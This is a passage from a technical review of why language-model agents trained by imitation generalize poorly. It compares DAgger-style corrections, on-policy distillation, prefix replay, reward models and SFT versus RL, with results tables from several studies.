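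How far this applies to agent-tuning depends on those assumptions. The bound above requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, but language models usually sample their text. If the expert's actions vary, the error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, but it still does not grow with length if the total reward is bounded. The proof works best for models that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do.

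The most doubtful assumption is that the student can represent the expert's policy exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to match GPT-4. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied such cases, giving the training of a weaker student on a powerful teacher as an example. They prove that the same loss can then select a policy much further from the expert than the best one available. On a squared measure of distance, the gap can grow in proportion to the length of the task. They also prove that any method that adds up a loss over steps, including the interactive ones, has this weakness in the worst case, so practice in the agent's own situations is not guaranteed to remove it.

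Foster and colleagues tested their theory with students that had the same network design as the expert. The students' shortfall did not grow with task length in a walking simulation or in the Atari game BeamRider, but it did in a task about closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer strings requiring a more complex expert.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue for measuring the expert's effort by the number of situations labeled rather than the number of whole trajectories. They prove that an interactive method needs fewer labels than ordinary imitation if mistakes are easy to recover from and interactive labels don't take much more effort to collect. In simulated robot control, their method matched or beat ordinary imitation on several tasks with half as many labels.

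All of these results are for agents that face the same kind of task in training and testing, so they don't show how an agent would perform in a new environment.

### DAgger and its versions for language-model agents

The best-known interactive method is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues first tested on problems such as steering a car in a racing game. It works like this:

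1. Train a policy on expert trajectories.
2. Let the policy act, and record every situation it reaches. The expert can take some of the turns, with a probability that falls from round to round.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each recorded situation.
4. Add the situations and the expert's answers to the dataset, and train a new policy on all of it.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

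If an agent tried to wash a tomato before walking to the sink, DAgger would add the expert's next action, walking to the sink, as a training target. AgentRefine also trains on this kind of correction, but in DAgger the mistakes come from the agent being trained.

After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy is at most $u\varepsilon_N T$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve on all the situations collected. So the guarantee is useful only if the student can learn what the expert does in those situations.

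The versions for language-model agents differ in who acts and what the student learns to match.

| Method | Who acts while collecting data | What the student learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-tuning | Expert | The expert's actions |
| DAgger | Student, with some expert turns | The expert's choice in every situation reached |
| On-policy expert corrections | Student first, then expert | The expert's actions after the switch |
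| On-policy distillation | Student | The expert's probabilities for each token, given what the student has written |
| Prefix replay | Expert, until the step that the student practises | The same probabilities, at that step only |

### The student starts and the expert finishes

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to fix software bugs. The agent works on a bug for a random number of turns, up to 30, and the expert then takes over without being told that another model wrote the earlier turns. In one example, the agent fails to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then finds and fixes it.

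The team kept an attempt only if the finished code passed its tests and computed the loss only on the expert's turns. They also removed attempts with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, already tuned on 2,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude also served as the expert. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub.

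| Further training data | Problems resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 expert trajectories | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert trajectories | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert trajectories | 40.0 |
| Best mixture, with the student's turns in the loss | 31.8 |
| Best mixture, with repetitive attempts left in | 36.4 |

Replacing about 1,000 expert trajectories with corrections raised the score by four points, or 20 problems. Part of such a small difference could be due to chance. Comparisons with other teams' models are less certain. An earlier model trained on about 5,000 expert trajectories resolved 36.4% of the problems when Lauffer and colleagues reran it, but its developers report 40.2%.

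Practice in the student's own situations did not help by itself. When the 32-billion-parameter student trained only on its own successful attempts, with no expert turns, its score fell sharply. The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter student, with a 32-billion-parameter open model as the expert. Corrections raised this student's score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of these problems, from 13.3% to 17%. But when the team left in the repetitive attempts, about 8% of the data, the score fell to 11%, even though all of those attempts had succeeded.

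Lauffer and colleagues also measured covariate shift directly. They had students and the expert attempt ten problems 50 times each, and used another model to convert the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers. They measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. This distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and rose more slowly after that. The distance between different samples of the expert's attempts stayed low.

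This shows that the student and expert move apart even after the student has trained on the expert's trajectories, but not that the distance causes failures. A student could also move away from the expert by taking a different route that works. Each group had only ten attempts, very few for 4,096 dimensions, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values.

If the growing distance causes failures, corrections from later in an attempt should help more. With equal amounts of data, switches during turns 0–6 gave a score of 31.0%, turns 7–15 gave 32.4%, and turns 16–30 gave 32.6%. The order fits the explanation, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems out of 500.

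Corrections also had little effect on loops. GPT-5 classified the failures in which the agent never submitted any code. Loops accounted for 58.0% of these for the original student, 50.0% after further training on expert trajectories alone, and 53.7% after training on the best mixture. The share of attempts without a submission was almost the same for the last two, so corrections did not reduce looping more than ordinary expert data did.

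### The student and expert share the turns

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the expert is chosen at random to act, and the expert is chosen less often as training goes on. Whichever one acts, the expert also provides the action it would take, and the student trains on that action.

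The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for coding. They trained on 2,338 problems from SWE-Gym, a collection of real programming tasks with tests. The team set aside another 100 for testing and also used 466 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. These are the percentages resolved:

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench |
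|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| GRPO (a form of RL) | 8.0 | 11.6 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| SFT on expert trajectories | 15.0 | 22.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16.0 | 23.4 | 16.0 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, expert finishes | 16.0 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style | 17.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 29.8 |

The DAgger-style method did best in every column. On SWE-bench, it beat SFT by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger. But SFT alone had added 11.7 and 15.7 points, so most of the improvement came from ordinary imitation. The SWE-Gym differences are less informative because each point is one problem. GRPO trained on only 293 problems, so its low scores are not a fair measure of RL.

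On-policy distillation also trains the student on situations the student itself reached, but it did only slightly better than SFT for the smaller student. Li and colleagues think this is because a weak student's early attempts go wrong so quickly that the expert can offer few useful corrections. Early in training, after about 3,000 examples, the DAgger-style student resolved 20% of a 100-problem sample from SWE-bench, while the distilled one resolved 13%. On-policy distillation also requires the expert's token probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide.

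To check whether covariate shift had fallen, the team measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities were from the expert's in situations the student had reached. During SFT, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With the DAgger-style method, it stayed near 0.10. This is better evidence for the explanation than the distance between histories, because it measures how much the student and expert disagree about what to do in the student's own situations.

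Claude Opus 4.7 classified the failures in this study. Before training, the smaller student failed to submit any code in 47.9% of attempts, and 16.0% of those were loops, which is about 8% of all attempts. After SFT, only 2.4% of attempts ended without a submission, and loops were 30.5% of these, or less than 1% of the total. Ordinary imitation had therefore removed nearly all failures of this kind, leaving the DAgger-style method little to improve. (Loops in attempts that did end with a submission do not appear in these figures.)

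Both studies used the same commands in training and testing. SWE-bench contains new problems, but the agent still searches files, edits code and runs tests.

### When the expert's advice becomes unreliable

DAgger relies on the expert choosing good actions in whatever situations the student reaches. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a student can reach situations its teacher never would, where the teacher's guidance may be poor. Training on the student's histories covers the situations the student will face, but the teacher's guidance may be less reliable there than on its own histories.

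They express the trade-off as a bound. Let $\rho_t$ be the distribution of histories used for training at step $t$, and let $d_t$ be the distribution that the student reaches when it acts for itself. The gap between the ideal training objective and the actual one is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_t,\rho_t)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[e_t(h)]\Big],$$

averaged over tasks. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $B$ is the largest possible loss at a step, and $e_t(h)$ is the error from using the teacher's advice after history $h$ in place of ideal advice. On-policy distillation makes the first term zero but can make the second large. No one can measure the second term directly, because the ideal advice is unknown.

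One training method replays the start of a recorded teacher trajectory, has the student write the next action, and trains the student towards the teacher's token probabilities for that action, all without running the environment. The student is less likely to have followed the teacher as far as the later steps, so the method chooses step $t$ with probability proportional to $0.6^t$. In a long trajectory, about 78% of the chosen steps are among the first three.

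The team tested this on mathematics with a Python tool and on questions that require searching Wikipedia. For a student with 4 billion parameters, the average scores in mathematics were:

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | SFT | On-policy distillation | Prefix replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 55.5 | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
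| Qwen3, 30 billion | 62.7 | not reported | 51.1 | 52.5 |

On search tasks, prefix replay and on-policy distillation scored within 0.1 points of each other. Liao and colleagues say that prefix replay helps most when teacher and student differ greatly, but its advantage was smaller with the largest teacher (1.4 points) than with the middle-sized one (2.7 points). A better test of their idea kept the teacher fixed and changed which model generated the replayed histories. Students trained on histories from stronger models did worse than those trained on the teacher's own, as expected if the teacher's guidance is poor in unfamiliar situations.

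These results also weaken the case for covariate shift between turns. In prefix replay, the student never practises after its own earlier mistakes, yet it beat SFT by 11.1 points with the smallest teacher. Most of the benefit of on-policy distillation in these tasks must therefore come from something else, perhaps scoring the student's own wording token by token. But the mathematics tasks allow at most 16 tool calls, and mistakes may matter more in longer software tasks.

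A strong expert can also help in situations that a weaker agent has reached. When Claude took over from Lauffer and colleagues' larger student, 62.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 36% when the student worked alone.

### Learning what other actions would have done

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, use the agent's own actions without needing a reward or asking an expert about the results. At each situation in an expert trajectory, the untrained model proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. The team carries them out and records what happens, such as an error message or a changed web page.

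They use the outcomes in two ways. The first, done before ordinary agent-tuning, is to train the model to predict the result of each action. Ordinary agent-tuning does not usually include this training. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(s' \mid s,a)$ summed over all the recorded examples, where $s$ is a situation, $a$ an alternative action and $s'$ the result. The second is to have the model compare the outcomes and explain why the expert's action was better, then train it to write the explanation followed by the expert's action.

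Both methods beat ordinary imitation in all eight environments and with all three models. The team also ran what it calls out-of-domain tests in three of them:

| Test and model | No training | Imitation | Predicting outcomes | Explaining outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.7 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
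| Tool use, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Search questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Search questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 33.1 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Search questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

(The search scores measure overlap with the reference answer, and the others are success rates.)

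The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld. After training by imitation alone, its success rate was 80.5% on the ordinary test and 63.3% on the harder one. When it had also learned to predict outcomes, the rates were 85.9% and 78.1%, a smaller drop. The gains in tool use were uneven, and some were about one percentage point.

These tests are easier than tests in a new environment. The agents had trained in ALFWorld, and the tool-use tests changed the situation by removing a function, leaving out an argument or lengthening the context. In the terms used for Agent-FLAN and AgentGym, all three environments are held-in.

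The outcomes seem to matter more than the extra reasoning. In WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.3% after imitation training and 58.6% after training to predict outcomes. Training it on explanations written without seeing any outcomes lowered the score to 25.0%. Using the alternative actions only as examples of worse choices, with direct preference optimisation, gave 53.1%.

But each alternative action is only one step away from the expert's path, and the model does not learn what to do after taking it. The gains therefore support a slightly different explanation from DAgger's. Expert trajectories don't show the results of other actions, and learning those results can help an agent even if it never practises recovering from mistakes.

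### Why a renamed command fails the first time

Compounding errors explain why one mistake can ruin a long task, and why an agent may keep failing once its history no longer looks like an expert's. They do not explain why the agent makes its first mistake after a command is renamed.

When Fu and colleagues changed the word order of the pick-up command, Agent-FLAN used the old order on its first attempt to take the tomato. Nothing had gone wrong yet, so the prompt was unfamiliar because the researchers had changed it, not because the agent's earlier actions had taken it off the expert's path. Covariate shift from the agent's own actions could explain many of the later outdated calls that Gu and colleagues counted in SciWorld, but not the first.

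DAgger would not give the student the missing practice either if it ran only in the original environment. The student would reach many new situations there, but the list of commands would be the same in all of them. The student would need training environments with different command names, which is the remedy that follows from the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

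## Explanation four: imitation rewards copying rather than success

Unlike the first three explanations, which attribute the failures to the training data, the fourth attributes them to the loss. An agent can usually complete a task in several ways, but agent-tuning raises the probability of the one sequence the expert wrote and lowers the probability of the others, including those that would also succeed. RL instead raises the probability of whichever of the model's own attempts succeed.

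Direct comparisons of SFT and RL often favour RL, but the most careful one suggests that RL's advantage comes mainly from training on the model's own outputs. SFT can match RL when its examples stay close to what the model would have written itself.

### The two updates side by side

Let $\tau$ be a full trajectory for the instruction $u$, and let $\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid u)$ be the sum of the log-probabilities of its thoughts and actions. The two methods move the model's parameters in these directions:

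$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid u)\big]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(u,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid u)\big]$$

$A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better an attempt's reward is than the average of the model's attempts at the same task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out two differences between RL and SFT. RL trains the model on its own sequences instead of someone else's. It also gives poor attempts a negative weight, which makes them less likely, and SFT has no equivalent.

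In the lettuce task that Yao and colleagues wrote out, the expert looks in the fridge before finding the lettuce on the dining table. Going straight to the table would also have worked. Suppose a model can attempt the task in only three ways, with the invented probabilities below. The model gives each sequence a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. The last two columns show the relative size of the first change to each score.

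| Sequence | Reward | Starting probability | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge first (demonstrated) | 1 | 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.03 |
| Table first | 1 | 0.6 | −0.60 | +0.18 |
| Tries to wash the lettuce too early and never recovers | 0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

SFT changes the demonstrated sequence's score by $1-p$ and the others by $-p$, where $p$ is the sequence's probability. The table-first sequence works and is shorter, but SFT lowers its score twice as much as the failing sequence's because the model gives it twice the probability. RL changes each score by $p(r-0.7)$, where $r$ is the reward and 0.7 is the model's average reward. This raises the scores of both working sequences, and raises the table-first sequence's score more because the model already preferred it.

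If both working sequences started with probabilities close to zero, the model would hardly ever succeed, so RL would have almost nothing to reinforce. SFT could still teach the demonstrated sequence.

The example also depends on having only one demonstration. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows that minimising the SFT loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. With enough demonstrations of both sequences, SFT would therefore learn both, in the proportions that the experts used.

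### New rules for a card game and a navigation task

The best-known evidence for this explanation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images, on two tasks and then changed the tasks' rules.

The first task is the make-24 card game that Lin and colleagues later adapted. Face cards again counted as 10 during training. In the test, jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of them. The second task, V-IRL, is to follow directions along real city streets. In training, the model turned using compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

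Each task had a text version and a version with images. The team first gave the model some SFT, then continued from that point with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computing power. These are the results under the new rules, in percent:

| Test | Before the split | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, hands solved | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, hands solved | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
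| Navigation in text, steps correct | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, steps correct | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. SFT generally improved performance under the training rules, so the drops were not simply the result of failed training. The exception was the card game with images, where ten more SFT runs with different settings never got much above 30%, even under the training rule.

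These effects differ greatly in size. In the card game, RL gained only about three points and still failed on about 85% of hands. The effect was much larger in navigation, where SFT reduced the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%. That drop does not establish Lambert's conclusion that SFT had destroyed the model's spatial reasoning, because a model that worked out each turn correctly but wrote "east" instead of "left" would also score close to zero. The routes that Chu and colleagues print start with a turn, and an attempt ends after too many wrong answers, so such a model might never reach the "forward" steps, which have the same name under both rules. Lin and colleagues found this kind of failure in Sokoban, where the model still chose good moves but gave them their old names.

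Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the images. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones. Its success rate was 23.6% before the RL and SFT runs split, and it rose to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT. They also trained the model on New York streets and tested it on routes worldwide. This test had only 18 routes, of which the model completed three (16.7%) before the split, 14 (77.8%) after RL and two (11.1%) after SFT. However, the RL reward included a penalty for misreading cards or missing landmarks, so RL directly trained the model to recognise what was in the images.

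### What the reward measured

The card game fits the fourth explanation well, because RL rewarded any valid equation that came to 24. The navigation task does not fit it well, because the model earned its reward for the correct action at each point, and the team judged steps by whether they matched an expert's route. RL could not have gained much there by accepting alternative routes, yet its advantage over SFT was largest on this task. SFT did, however, train the model to copy the exact wording of the notes it wrote before each action, while RL left that wording free.

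RL also differed in letting the model try again. A checking program flagged wrong answers, and the model could make up to five attempts at each hand of cards. Chu and colleagues varied this limit while keeping the total computing power the same. With one attempt, RL improved the score under the new card rule by only 0.5 points. The gain was 2.2 points with three attempts, 3.0 with five, and 6.0 with ten. Most of the benefit therefore depended on practice with feedback, which expert trajectories lack, according to the second and third explanations.

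Chu and colleagues tested whether SFT could benefit from the same kind of practice by training a model on card-game records that included wrong answers and the checker's messages. Its performance under the new rule still got worse. They conclude that SFT itself, not its data, causes the memorising. The experiment shows that adding mistakes is not enough, but the conclusion is too broad, since Lin and colleagues later removed much of the gap by varying the prompts.

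RL also failed without some SFT first. When the team applied it directly to the original Llama model in the text version of the card game, no run improved. The model wrote long, rambling responses that the program could not extract an answer from, so there was little success to reinforce. SFT fixed the output format and made RL possible. This requirement depends on the starting model, and Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained a different model with RL without this step.

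Too much SFT caused the opposite problem. RL could not restore the performance of a navigation model that started out getting less than 1% of steps right under the new rule. RL reinforces what a model already does at least occasionally, so it may be unable to recover an ability that earlier training has almost eliminated.

### Staying close to the starting model

One proposed reason for RL's advantage is that it changes the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by measuring how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They used RL or SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, instruction-following and programming. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.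 Larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off between new and existing abilities after SFT on science questions.

The team found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. They also proved a result that explains why RL should keep this divergence small. When the reward is simply success or failure, and some further conditions hold, RL ends at the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy.

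In the lettuce example, that policy drops the failing sequence and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving them probabilities of 1/7 and 6/7. The divergence from the starting policy is then

$$\tfrac17\ln\frac{1/7}{0.1}+\tfrac67\ln\frac{6/7}{0.6}=\ln\frac{1}{0.7}\approx0.36.$$

SFT ends with only the demonstrated sequence, for a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1)\approx2.30$.

The proof assumes that each update fits the model almost exactly to its own successful outputs. Ordinary RL takes small steps instead, and in this example it would increasingly favour the table-first sequence. Even if it ended up using only that sequence, which is not the closest solution, the divergence would be $\ln(1/0.6)\approx0.51$, still far below SFT's.

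To test the idea more directly, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task with several correct answers. A small network labelled pictures of handwritten digits, and only had to get odd or even right, so any even digit was a correct label for a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the team measured how much of that it forgot. One SFT version trained it to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. RL rewarded any label that was correctly odd or even, and the network forgot less than in that SFT version.

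They then changed the examples that SFT copied. For each picture, they calculated the correct set of label probabilities closest to the network's existing predictions, and trained the network on labels drawn from those probabilities. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. Both results count against the strongest form of this explanation, because only the examples had changed and the loss was still the imitation loss.

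A third experiment asked whether learning from bad answers explains RL's advantage. The team compared four methods on science questions:

| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers? | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Smaller |
| "1–0 Reinforce" | The model's own | No | Smaller |
| SFT | Another model's | No | Larger |
| SimPO | Another model's | Yes | Larger |

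Models trained with the two methods that used their own answers also forgot less. "1–0 Reinforce" is the most informative method because it is essentially fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers. The model is still imitating, but it imitates itself and generates new examples as it changes. A model's own successes are not always enough, however, since Lauffer and colleagues' larger software agent did much worse after training only on its own successful attempts.

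The evidence is weaker for language models than for the small network. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task, but 71% in the language models. The proof also concerns KL divergence in one direction, while the best predictor uses the other, though both directions predicted forgetting well in the digit task. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence on the new task should damage older abilities.

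Forgetting is also only part of the problem with agents. It could explain why Xia and colleagues' model got worse at SciWorld after training on ALFWorld, and it fits Lin and colleagues' finding that limiting changes to a model's parameters helped it follow renamed moves. But the experiments on forgetting do not test whether a model has learned something that works in a new environment, which is different from keeping old abilities.

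### Changes inside the model

Another proposed mechanism is that SFT quickly builds specialised internal features that suit the training examples. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for these features in models trained on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, the models copied worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. For RL, they received a reward for correct final answers. These are three of the eight test scores, in percent:

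| Model and training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

The larger model's common-sense score fell by 47.5 points after SFT on mathematics and barely changed after RL. The smaller model's score rose from 20.1% to 50.5% with RL, but this gain is harder to interpret because each question has five options, so the model started at chance level. RL may have helped it use knowledge it already had rather than teaching it common sense.

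To look inside the models, Shi and colleagues trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of different models using one shared set of features. Each feature is a pattern that is active for only some inputs. Let $w_0$ be the weight that a feature has in reconstructing the original model's activity and $w_1$ its weight for the trained model. The ratio

$$\frac{w_1}{w_0+w_1}$$

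is 0.5 for a feature that matters equally to both models and close to 1 for a feature found almost only in the trained one.

Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many above 0.8 and RL produced few. The team also listed the 50 most distinctive features at five points during training. Many features stayed on the list from early on with SFT, whereas the list kept changing with RL and settled only towards the end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

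This agrees with the finding that RL stays closer to the starting model, but the loss may not be the only cause. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. SFT also trained on another model's reasoning, while RL used the model's own. Either difference could produce more new features.

Shi and colleagues then changed features directly. For each of five question-answering tasks, they took the questions that the original model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model across all five tasks, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

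Switching these features off made the smaller RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the task. Strengthening the same features in the original model made it answer 21% to 38% of them correctly. The effects were similar on two tasks that were not used to choose the features. The features therefore affect the answers, and the original model could reach some of the right answers without new training.

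But the choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The RL model initially got every question right and the original model got every one wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the original model's. In PIQA, one of the two additional tasks, each question has two options, so switching away from a wrong answer always gives the right one. The published tables have no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

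These experiments also provide more evidence about RL than about SFT. The team did not test whether switching off the specialised features that SFT had created would restore the lost abilities, so the link between those features and memorising is a correlation.

### Choosing among attempts instead of tuning the agent

If copying an expert damages the acting model, another option is to leave that model unchanged and train a separate reward model to judge attempts, as Xia and colleagues do in *AgentRM*. To collect training data, they tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on expert trajectories from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, then had it explore other tasks in those environments by trying several actions at each point. They estimated the value of each situation from the final rewards of the attempts that passed through it. The reward model, which also has 8 billion parameters, learned to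 predict these values.

In the test, Llama 3 8B Instruct, without agent-tuning, attempted each task five times, and the reward model picked one attempt. An asterisk marks the environments that supplied the reward model's training data. Scores are mostly progress rates, in percent.

| Environment | One attempt | Best of five, chosen by the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop* | 57.8 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld* | 51.1 | 67.7 |
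| SciWorld* | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 70.6 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| PDDL | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| Looking up information with tools | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Editing to-do lists and spreadsheets | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| Published average | 52.7 | 61.5 |

The average score rose by 8.8 points, and the gain extended beyond the three environments the reward model was trained on. Across the other six, the average weighted by number of test tasks rose from about 51 to 61, although the PDDL score fell.

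Having five attempts was not enough on its own. When an untrained Llama model chose among them, the average was 52.1, slightly below the score for a single attempt. The improvement therefore came from learning to judge attempts. (The paper also claims a lead of four points over the best general agent. This uses a more expensive search that scored 63.3, and it passes over ATLAS, an agent that scored 64.9 after training in seven of the nine environments.)

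Xia and colleagues' tuned agents got worse outside the one environment they had trained in, whereas a reward model trained in one environment mostly helped in the others as well. The fourth explanation predicts this, but the two methods differ in more than their objective. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, and the acting model kept all its original abilities.

The paper's test of reworded ALFWorld commands adds less evidence than it seems to. With the reward model, the untuned agent completed 54.5% of tasks under the original wording and an average of 51.3% under the four rewordings. But a small drop was likely, because Llama 3 8B Instruct had lost little from rewording in Fu and colleagues' earlier test. The paper's scores for AgentGym, Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine are identical to those in that test, so they are not a second measurement.

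A reward model can help only if the acting model gives it a good attempt to choose from. With the same reward model, Llama 3 70B gained 12.6 points, while Llama 3.2 1B gained 2.9. For a weak model that rarely finds a working sequence of actions, expert demonstrations may still be the quickest way to provide one.

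## Whether better demonstrations are enough

If the first three explanations are right, the failures come from the training data, and supervised training on different data should remove them. Some evidence supports this. Lin and colleagues' models learned to follow renamed moves after training with random names, and AgentRefine did better in new environments after training on corrections. Longer training, better solutions, ordinary conversations, more environments, and past trajectories in the prompt have each helped in some tests. But most of the tests used tasks close to the training tasks, and few used reworded commands, so it is still uncertain whether better demonstrations are enough.

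### Training for longer

A test early in training can make SFT look worse than it is. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems. The solutions came from the larger Qwen3-32B and included long chains of thought, and the team kept only those with correct answers. Training made eight passes through the data, or 640 steps. These are the average scores from three training runs, in percent:

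| Training step | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 |
| 40 | 88.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 |

All four scores had dropped by step 20 but ended higher than they started. A researcher who stopped after one pass through the data (80 steps) would conclude that the training had harmed instruction-following, but after all eight passes would conclude that it had helped.

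Unfinished answers probably account for part of the dip. At step 20, answers to science questions averaged about 23,300 tokens, compared with 1,000 before training. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many answers must have hit it before reaching a conclusion.

Repeating examples also helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of steps and batch size, 2,500 examples shown eight times gave a science score of 59.9%, while 20,000 examples shown once gave 46.8%. But when the learning rate was doubled and kept constant over 16 passes, scores eventually fell in most tests, including mathematics.

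Instruction-following did not always recover. After the same training, Granite-4.1-8B's IFEval score was still 42.3%, down from 55.2%, and InternLM2.5-20B's was 46.9%, down from 51.1%. An agent needs to follow instructions to use a reworded list of commands, so it may still handle rewording poorly even if its science or programming ability recovers.

Each of these tests consists of one question and one answer, with no environment to act in. The closest evidence from agents comes from Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on some types of task in ALFWorld and SciWorld, then tested it on other types. Success on the new types often kept improving well beyond ten passes through the data, even though the loss on validation trajectories had been rising since the first few passes. However, success dropped sharply at some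 later checkpoints.

Those tests used the same commands as training. Longer training helped less when researchers changed the commands. Gu and colleagues' agents still did worse in SciWorld when commands had new names, even after eight passes through the training data. Lin and colleagues' models could follow renamed moves early in training but lost that ability as training continued.

### Better solutions and stronger models

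Ren and colleagues also kept the loss and the training schedule fixed and changed the solutions. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B, from one run each:

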